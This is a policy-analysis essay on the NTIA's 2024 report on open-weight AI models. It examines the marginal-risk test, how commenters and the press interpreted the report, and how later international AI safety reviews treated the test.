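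The runway is the only part of the plan that anyone measures. CAISI's estimates are a reasonable substitute for direct comparisons of open and closed models while the best open models are Chinese. UK AISI and private researchers also make direct comparisons, as Barry does in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. But since BIS dropped the export rule, no known federal policy depends on the length of the runway. That could change, because Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers and established a body that he calls the Super Intelligence Force. As of November 2026, CAISI could tell the White House if it found that an American company was about to publish weights that would give amateurs serious help with a weapon, but there was no published procedure for what should happen next.

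## How supporters and critics of open weights judged the reasoning

Organisations argued over NTIA's standard before the agency applied it, in comments collected until late March 2024. Several of them later responded to the report, and most welcomed its advice against restrictions, though for different reasons. Some readers credited NTIA with a firmer conclusion than it had reached.

### Broad agreement on the test

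NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" that a framework of marginal risks and benefits was appropriate. In the endnote to that sentence, it quoted 17 of the 332 comments as examples, including comments from Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, Mozilla, several business associations and civil-society groups, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. That range is good evidence of wide support, but 17 examples can't show how many commenters agreed, and the endnote quotes nobody who disagreed.

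The commenters also endorsed a simpler idea than the one NTIA used. All 17 wrote about marginal risk, but in the quoted passages none of them mentions marginal benefit or clearly proposes a comparison with open models already in circulation, the comparison NTIA thought most relevant to restrictions. Microsoft came closest when it asked for a comparison with "existing systems".

Weighing marginal risks without marginal benefits can skew the result. The software company Databricks told the agency that the benefits of open models "substantially outweigh the marginal risks", so the government should allow open weights even for the most advanced models. If Databricks meant all the benefits of open models, it was comparing total benefits with only the added risks. Suppose, for illustration, that open models as a group bring benefits worth 10 and harms worth 12, and that a planned release accounts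 for 1 of the benefit and 2 of the harm. Comparing the total benefit of 10 with the added harm of 2 would favor the release, even though the release adds more harm than benefit.

| What the analyst compares | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| All open models, including the planned one | 10 | 12 |
| Only what the planned release adds | 1 | 2 |
| All the benefits, but only the harm the release adds | 10 | 2 |

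Harm exceeds benefit in both consistent comparisons, but in the mixed one the benefit looks five times as large as the harm. NTIA's definition avoids this mistake because it applies the same conditions to benefits and risks.

### A reason to wait or a reason to do research

Some commenters used the marginal risk test to argue against rules. GitHub, which hosts software code, wrote that the available evidence of marginal risk "does not substantiate government restrictions". BSA, a trade association for software companies, wanted the government to consider specific policies only as understanding of marginal risk improved, so a lack of research would delay even the discussion of policy.

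The AI Policy and Governance Working Group asked NTIA to direct government agencies to assess marginal risks, pay for research on them, and build the assessments into procurement. Procurement was the most practical of these suggestions, since the government decides what it buys. NTIA also mentioned procurement rules in its comparison of policies, but as a way to support open models.

Kapoor and colleagues, whose paper gave NTIA the idea of marginal risk, had found the evidence for it weak for several kinds of misuse. That is close to GitHub's premise, but they called for more empirical work. They also expected the risk to change as models and society's defences changed, so a weak result in 2024 would need checking again.

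The Johns Hopkins specialists accepted the marginal risk test and used it to list what nobody had measured. NTIA quoted them as saying that none of the small studies so far had evaluated how much a model deliberately trained on relevant data, such as the virology literature, would help someone develop a biological weapon, and that no one had studied language models and biological design tools in combination. They also knew of no published evaluation of how much tools such as Evo or RFdiffusion, which designs proteins, could help with weapon design.

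BSA and Johns Hopkins both acknowledged the same lack of understanding, but BSA wanted policymakers to wait until they understood more, while Johns Hopkins wanted export controls ready in case they became necessary. The Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) limits these to narrowly targeted controls on models with worrying biological abilities. NTIA ended up closer to Johns Hopkins on this point because it wanted officials to set thresholds and plan responses before any danger appeared.

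The US Chamber of Commerce supported the test, arguing that risk depends on context. It quoted guidance from NIST, the standards agency, that the level of risk acceptable to organisations or society varies with the application. This fits NTIA's plan to track each danger separately. But the quotation is an argument for setting an absolute limit on risk, which NTIA's three conditions leave out. A commenter can want both such a limit and a test of marginal risk, which is the difference in risk between two situations.

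### Commenters who questioned the test or wanted something else

Supporters of openness also raised objections beyond the demand for evidence. The Abundance Institute (2024) thought NTIA meant to divide the spectrum from closed to open models into categories, judge the risks and benefits of each, and assign regulatory burdens accordingly. It called drawing such lines in a principled way "difficult if not impossible".

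The Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, also held that there is no decisive definition of open or closed, and concluded that the government should focus on defining the marginal risks of more open systems. The two organisations disagreed about whether a comparison with blurred categories can be useful. The line is fairly clear for the question Biden asked, because the public either can or can't download the weights. The condition that a model be good at dangerous tasks is much harder to apply.

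*AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, makes a simpler objection: the market, not regulators, should decide how open models are. Reason wanted public policy to focus on working with industry to standardise and deploy systems for detecting and evaluating AI. This would keep some of the measurement in NTIA's plan, but buyers and developers would use the results, instead of the government using them to make decisions about publication.

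Hugging Face told the agency that the risks of open-weight models are in most cases broadly similar to those of any other part of a software system. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) compared restrictions on open models with past debates over encryption, and predicted that they would fail to reduce risk while slowing innovation and weakening American competitiveness. The comparison is fair about enforcement, since people can copy weights as easily as encryption software. It is less convincing about harm, because a model might teach someone how to commit a crime, which encryption can't do even if it helps hide one.

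On the other side, the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommends better methods for monitoring AI and forecasting when highly capable systems might arrive. It also recommends that the government prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. NTIA's plan largely meets the request for monitoring but leaves restrictions on weights as a future possibility. The group's summary doesn't define "high-risk", so how far the group disagrees with NTIA depends on who would decide that a model qualifies and on what evidence.

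Anthony Barrett, who commented as an individual, proposed that developers who plan to publish weights first offer the model through secured or structured access. Under his proposal, they would publish the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged over a sufficient time and they had enough confidence in their management of the risks, including misuse. This reverses NTIA's default, since developers would need grounds for confidence before a release.

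Barrett's idea also partly addresses NTIA's worry that restrictions would limit evidence gathering, because the waiting period would produce some evidence. But seeing little misuse while a model is available only through an API is weak evidence of what people will do once they can retrain it themselves.

OpenAI (2024) took a position between the two sides. It opened its comment by saying there are many paths to safe and beneficial AI, and it credited progress to innovation and free-market competition. In a passage that NTIA quoted, it added that as models become more powerful, decisions about whether and how to release them must become more sophisticated, but it didn't specify there whether developers or the government should make those decisions. It also called future catastrophic risks "inherently uncertain" and noted that scholars disagree about how likely they are and how soon they might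 arise.

Microsoft supported the marginal-risk test but warned that "unknown risks will emerge" even when developers take all reasonable precautions. The test is hard to apply to such risks, because analysts can compare only the dangers they have thought of.

NTIA cited the warnings from OpenAI, Microsoft and Johns Hopkins in a single endnote, along with Mozilla's reminder that much about AI's benefits is also unknown. The endnote supports a sentence about "significant uncertainty" over the harms and benefits of any specific use. That sentence fairly summarises what the comments have in common, but the commenters had offered uncertainty as a reason to be careful or to prepare. Under NTIA's default, developers are free to publish while the harms and benefits are uncertain, so the warnings counted only in favour of monitoring.

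### How supporters received the report

On the day the NTIA report was published, the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) praised the agency for focusing on marginal risks and calling for rigorous collection of evidence. The institute had asked for both in its comment. Its statement is also one of the more exact summaries of the report, describing the evidence of marginal risks as "still uncertain" and the restrictions as "not currently warranted".

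Nick Garcia, a lawyer at the consumer-rights group Public Knowledge, was more emphatic, saying that NTIA had correctly found that many of the "purported justifications" for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. He also welcomed the plan to expand the government's ability to monitor and respond, because flexible rules can adapt when the technology changes. His description of the evidence is accurate for most of the dangers NTIA examined, but it omits sexual abuse imagery, where NTIA found an added risk and still didn't recommend restricting the models.

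MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, quoted Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy & Technology, as saying there was not yet enough evidence of "novel risks" to justify new restrictions. NTIA's conditions don't require a risk to be novel. Old dangers such as fraud and fake intimate pictures can still grow when anyone can download a model. Bankston contrasted the evidence of novel risks with "much clearer evidence" of the benefits of openness, from security to competition. Like Databricks, he appears to have looked only at what was new about the risks but at all of the benefits.

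In response to the report, Mozilla's US policy director, Jenn Taylor Hodges, told MeriTalk that the government should put more resources into open-source AI so that it could become a counterweight to the largest technology companies. NTIA had been less hopeful about this, because it thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the companies that train the most advanced models.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported the report but wanted more regulation than most other supporters did. In *NTIA's Balanced Approach*, Venzke (2024), an ACLU policy lawyer, described the recommendation as "more than 'wait and see'" because it called for investment in staff and infrastructure. He added that support for open releases doesn't mean "a free pass for open foundation models", and he wanted suitably limited rules for their developers and for people who use the models harmfully.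 His proposals included enforcing existing civil-rights law, requiring tests and audits throughout development and use, passing privacy legislation, and banning particular uses, such as some kinds of facial recognition, when nothing else can prevent the harm.

Venzke's position shows that a government needs more evidence for some measures than for others. He opposed flat bans on publication without more evidence, because nobody yet knew what unique harms open models might cause. But an audit requirement or a civil-rights case depends only on whether the system does harm, not on proof that open weights make things worse than closed ones do.

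FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* drew attention to NTIA's suggestion that the government compel audits and disclosure "if appropriate". The Open Technology Institute, Public Knowledge, CDT, Mozilla and the ACLU did not object to this in their statements welcoming the report, though opponents of regulation might have been expected to. A likely reason is that most of the auditing burden would fall on companies that keep their weights private.

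### Criticism of the report

The most detailed criticism from a supporter of open weights came from the newsletter From the New World. *Doomsday Isn’t Coming, But Politicization Might Be* praised the report's weighing of marginal risks and benefits as unusually balanced for a government agency. It also praised the appendix grid on weapons for recognising that making a weapon is often harder than knowing how to make one, though for one row it questioned whether restricting information was better than changing the supply chain.

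The newsletter criticized the report on bias and definitions. NTIA had claimed that widely available weights significantly improve people's ability to test for discrimination. The newsletter replied that a legal test based on disparate impact, meaning a difference in outcomes between groups, doesn't require the weights. It noted that the AI discrimination lawsuit NTIA cited concerned a closed CV-screening tool.

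In effect, this objection applies NTIA's marginal-risk test to a benefit. If outsiders can detect bias equally well in a closed model, detection isn't a marginal benefit of open weights. The objection is only partly right, because researchers can tell from a model's outputs that it treats groups differently, but they may need to examine or retrain the model to find out why and correct it.

The newsletter could find no scientific basis for the threshold of tens of billions of parameters, though it acknowledged in a later correction that the threshold came from Biden. It also objected that NTIA used "foundation model" to mean "dual-use foundation model" while admitting that researchers use the term more broadly. This usage makes it easy to forget that evidence about ordinary foundation models may not apply to the dangerous class of models the order covers.

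The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thought the approach was consistent with sound practice in managing security risks. It described the requirement that marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits as "a relatively high standard" for government intervention, but didn't present this as a fault. Someone more worried about irreversible releases could object that the standard is too high.

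People who wanted restrictions seem to have published little criticism of the report. This may be partly because NTIA kept the option of restricting future models and adopted the Center for AI Policy's request for more monitoring. News coverage may also have played a part, since both outside groups that MeriTalk quoted favoured openness.

In a comment under the newsletter, an anonymous reader who took the larger dangers seriously conceded that the models of July 2024 would not cause an existential catastrophe. The reader considered NTIA's position sensible as long as restriction was a real option. The reader also suggested that people who wanted restrictions on current models mostly hoped to set a precedent for more powerful ones, and that a clear road map of when restrictions would apply might ease that pressure. This is one person's opinion, but the reader named a condition that the government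 hadn't met by November 2026.

The strongest case against NTIA's reasoning came in two 2025 works about AI policy more generally, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and *Superintelligence Strategy*. Both dispute that a lack of proof should favour release, a larger disagreement than whether marginal risk is the right thing to measure.

### Support for openness or no conclusion

NTIA itself encouraged people to read the report as an endorsement of open models. It titled its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation" and opened it by describing its recommendations as "embracing openness" while calling for active monitoring. The fact sheet it published the same day has a more cautious title, about monitoring without mandating restrictions, but in its first sentence NTIA (2024) again described the recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful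 models widely available.

NTIA advised the government to let developers publish weights and to encourage innovation with open models. But it treated active promotion of openness as a separate policy option and warned that this might well make many of the risks worse. Supporting a developer's freedom to publish is also different from finding that publication does more good than harm.

NTIA reached no conclusion on that question. It wrote in its summary of the evidence that models were changing too rapidly to conclude whether open models pose more marginal risks than benefits "(or vice versa)". The same page repeats the sentence as a highlighted quotation in large type, but without those three words. A reader who skimmed the page would learn that NTIA couldn't show that the risks were greater, but might miss that it couldn't show that the benefits were greater either.

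Several readers took a positive verdict from the report. DailyAI's *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses ‘open’ AI models* stated that the policy acknowledged the risks of misuse but held that "the benefits outweigh the risks". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote that NTIA took a "cautious yet optimistic view" that the benefits would outweigh the risks. NTIA had used "cautious yet optimistic" to describe its recommended path, which included preparing for future models that might need a different approach, rather than to make that prediction.

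Other accounts omitted or misstated the time limit on NTIA's advice. Broadband Breakfast's *Biden-Harris Administration Wants to Keep AI Models Open* (2024) reported that NTIA wanted large models to remain accessible to everyone. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote that the advice against restrictions applied to "currently available systems". Read literally, that would give the advice almost no effect, because a restriction couldn't affect those systems. NTIA wrote "at this time", which also covers models that developers would publish in the following months.

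The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, quoted the central recommendation accurately and at length, but stopped just before the sentence in which NTIA said it wanted to preserve the option of restricting certain classes of weights. FedScoop, by contrast, told readers at the top of its article that the report was "ultimately inconclusive" on whether restrictions were needed. That describes the evidence accurately, although NTIA's advice for the present was definite.

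These differences affect how much the monitoring matters. If NTIA had shown that the benefits outweigh the risks, monitoring would be a precaution that a government short of money might reasonably postpone. But NTIA found that the evidence couldn't settle the matter, so monitoring was the way to find out whether its advice was still right. The government later kept the advice but built little of the monitoring, which is more consistent with reading the report as an endorsement than with its text.

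### The test in later expert reviews

The marginal-risk standard gained authority after NTIA used it. The *International AI Safety Report* cited three sources for the "high-level consensus" it found in January 2025. It also cited one of them for a warning about accumulating risks, which the 2025 review called a "boiling frog" scenario. At least some supporters of the test therefore knew its main weakness, so the agreement did not mean that experts considered the test sufficient.

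The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* presented marginal risk as a way to keep interventions proportional to the danger, which is close to NTIA's reason for using it. Under the report's method, however, companies or regulators first decide how much risk is tolerable. NTIA gave its advice before anyone had set such a threshold, so by the report's standard it had applied only part of the method.

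The 2025 review also noted that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. Suppose a new open model writes much more convincing fraudulent emails than its predecessors, but in the same year email providers learn to block nearly all of them. The new model may then add no more harm than earlier ones did. This supports strengthening defences, as NTIA and many commenters preferred. But a finding of low marginal risk depends on the defences staying in place, so a government that relied on it would have to keep checking them as well as the models.

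In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described marginal risk as one approach to judging open models, rather than as a consensus, and attached the caution about accumulating risks. The change may reflect a different writing style more than a change of mind, since both editions treat the weakness in much the same way.

Some developers of open models have accepted that comparing marginal risk isn't enough. Z.AI helped write the 2026 guidelines by Tse and colleagues, which add fixed limits, or red lines, to the comparison. The company publishes some of the most capable open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in lenient rules, which makes its support for fixed limits more informative. But the guidelines are voluntary, and each developer would decide for itself whether its model had crossed a limit.
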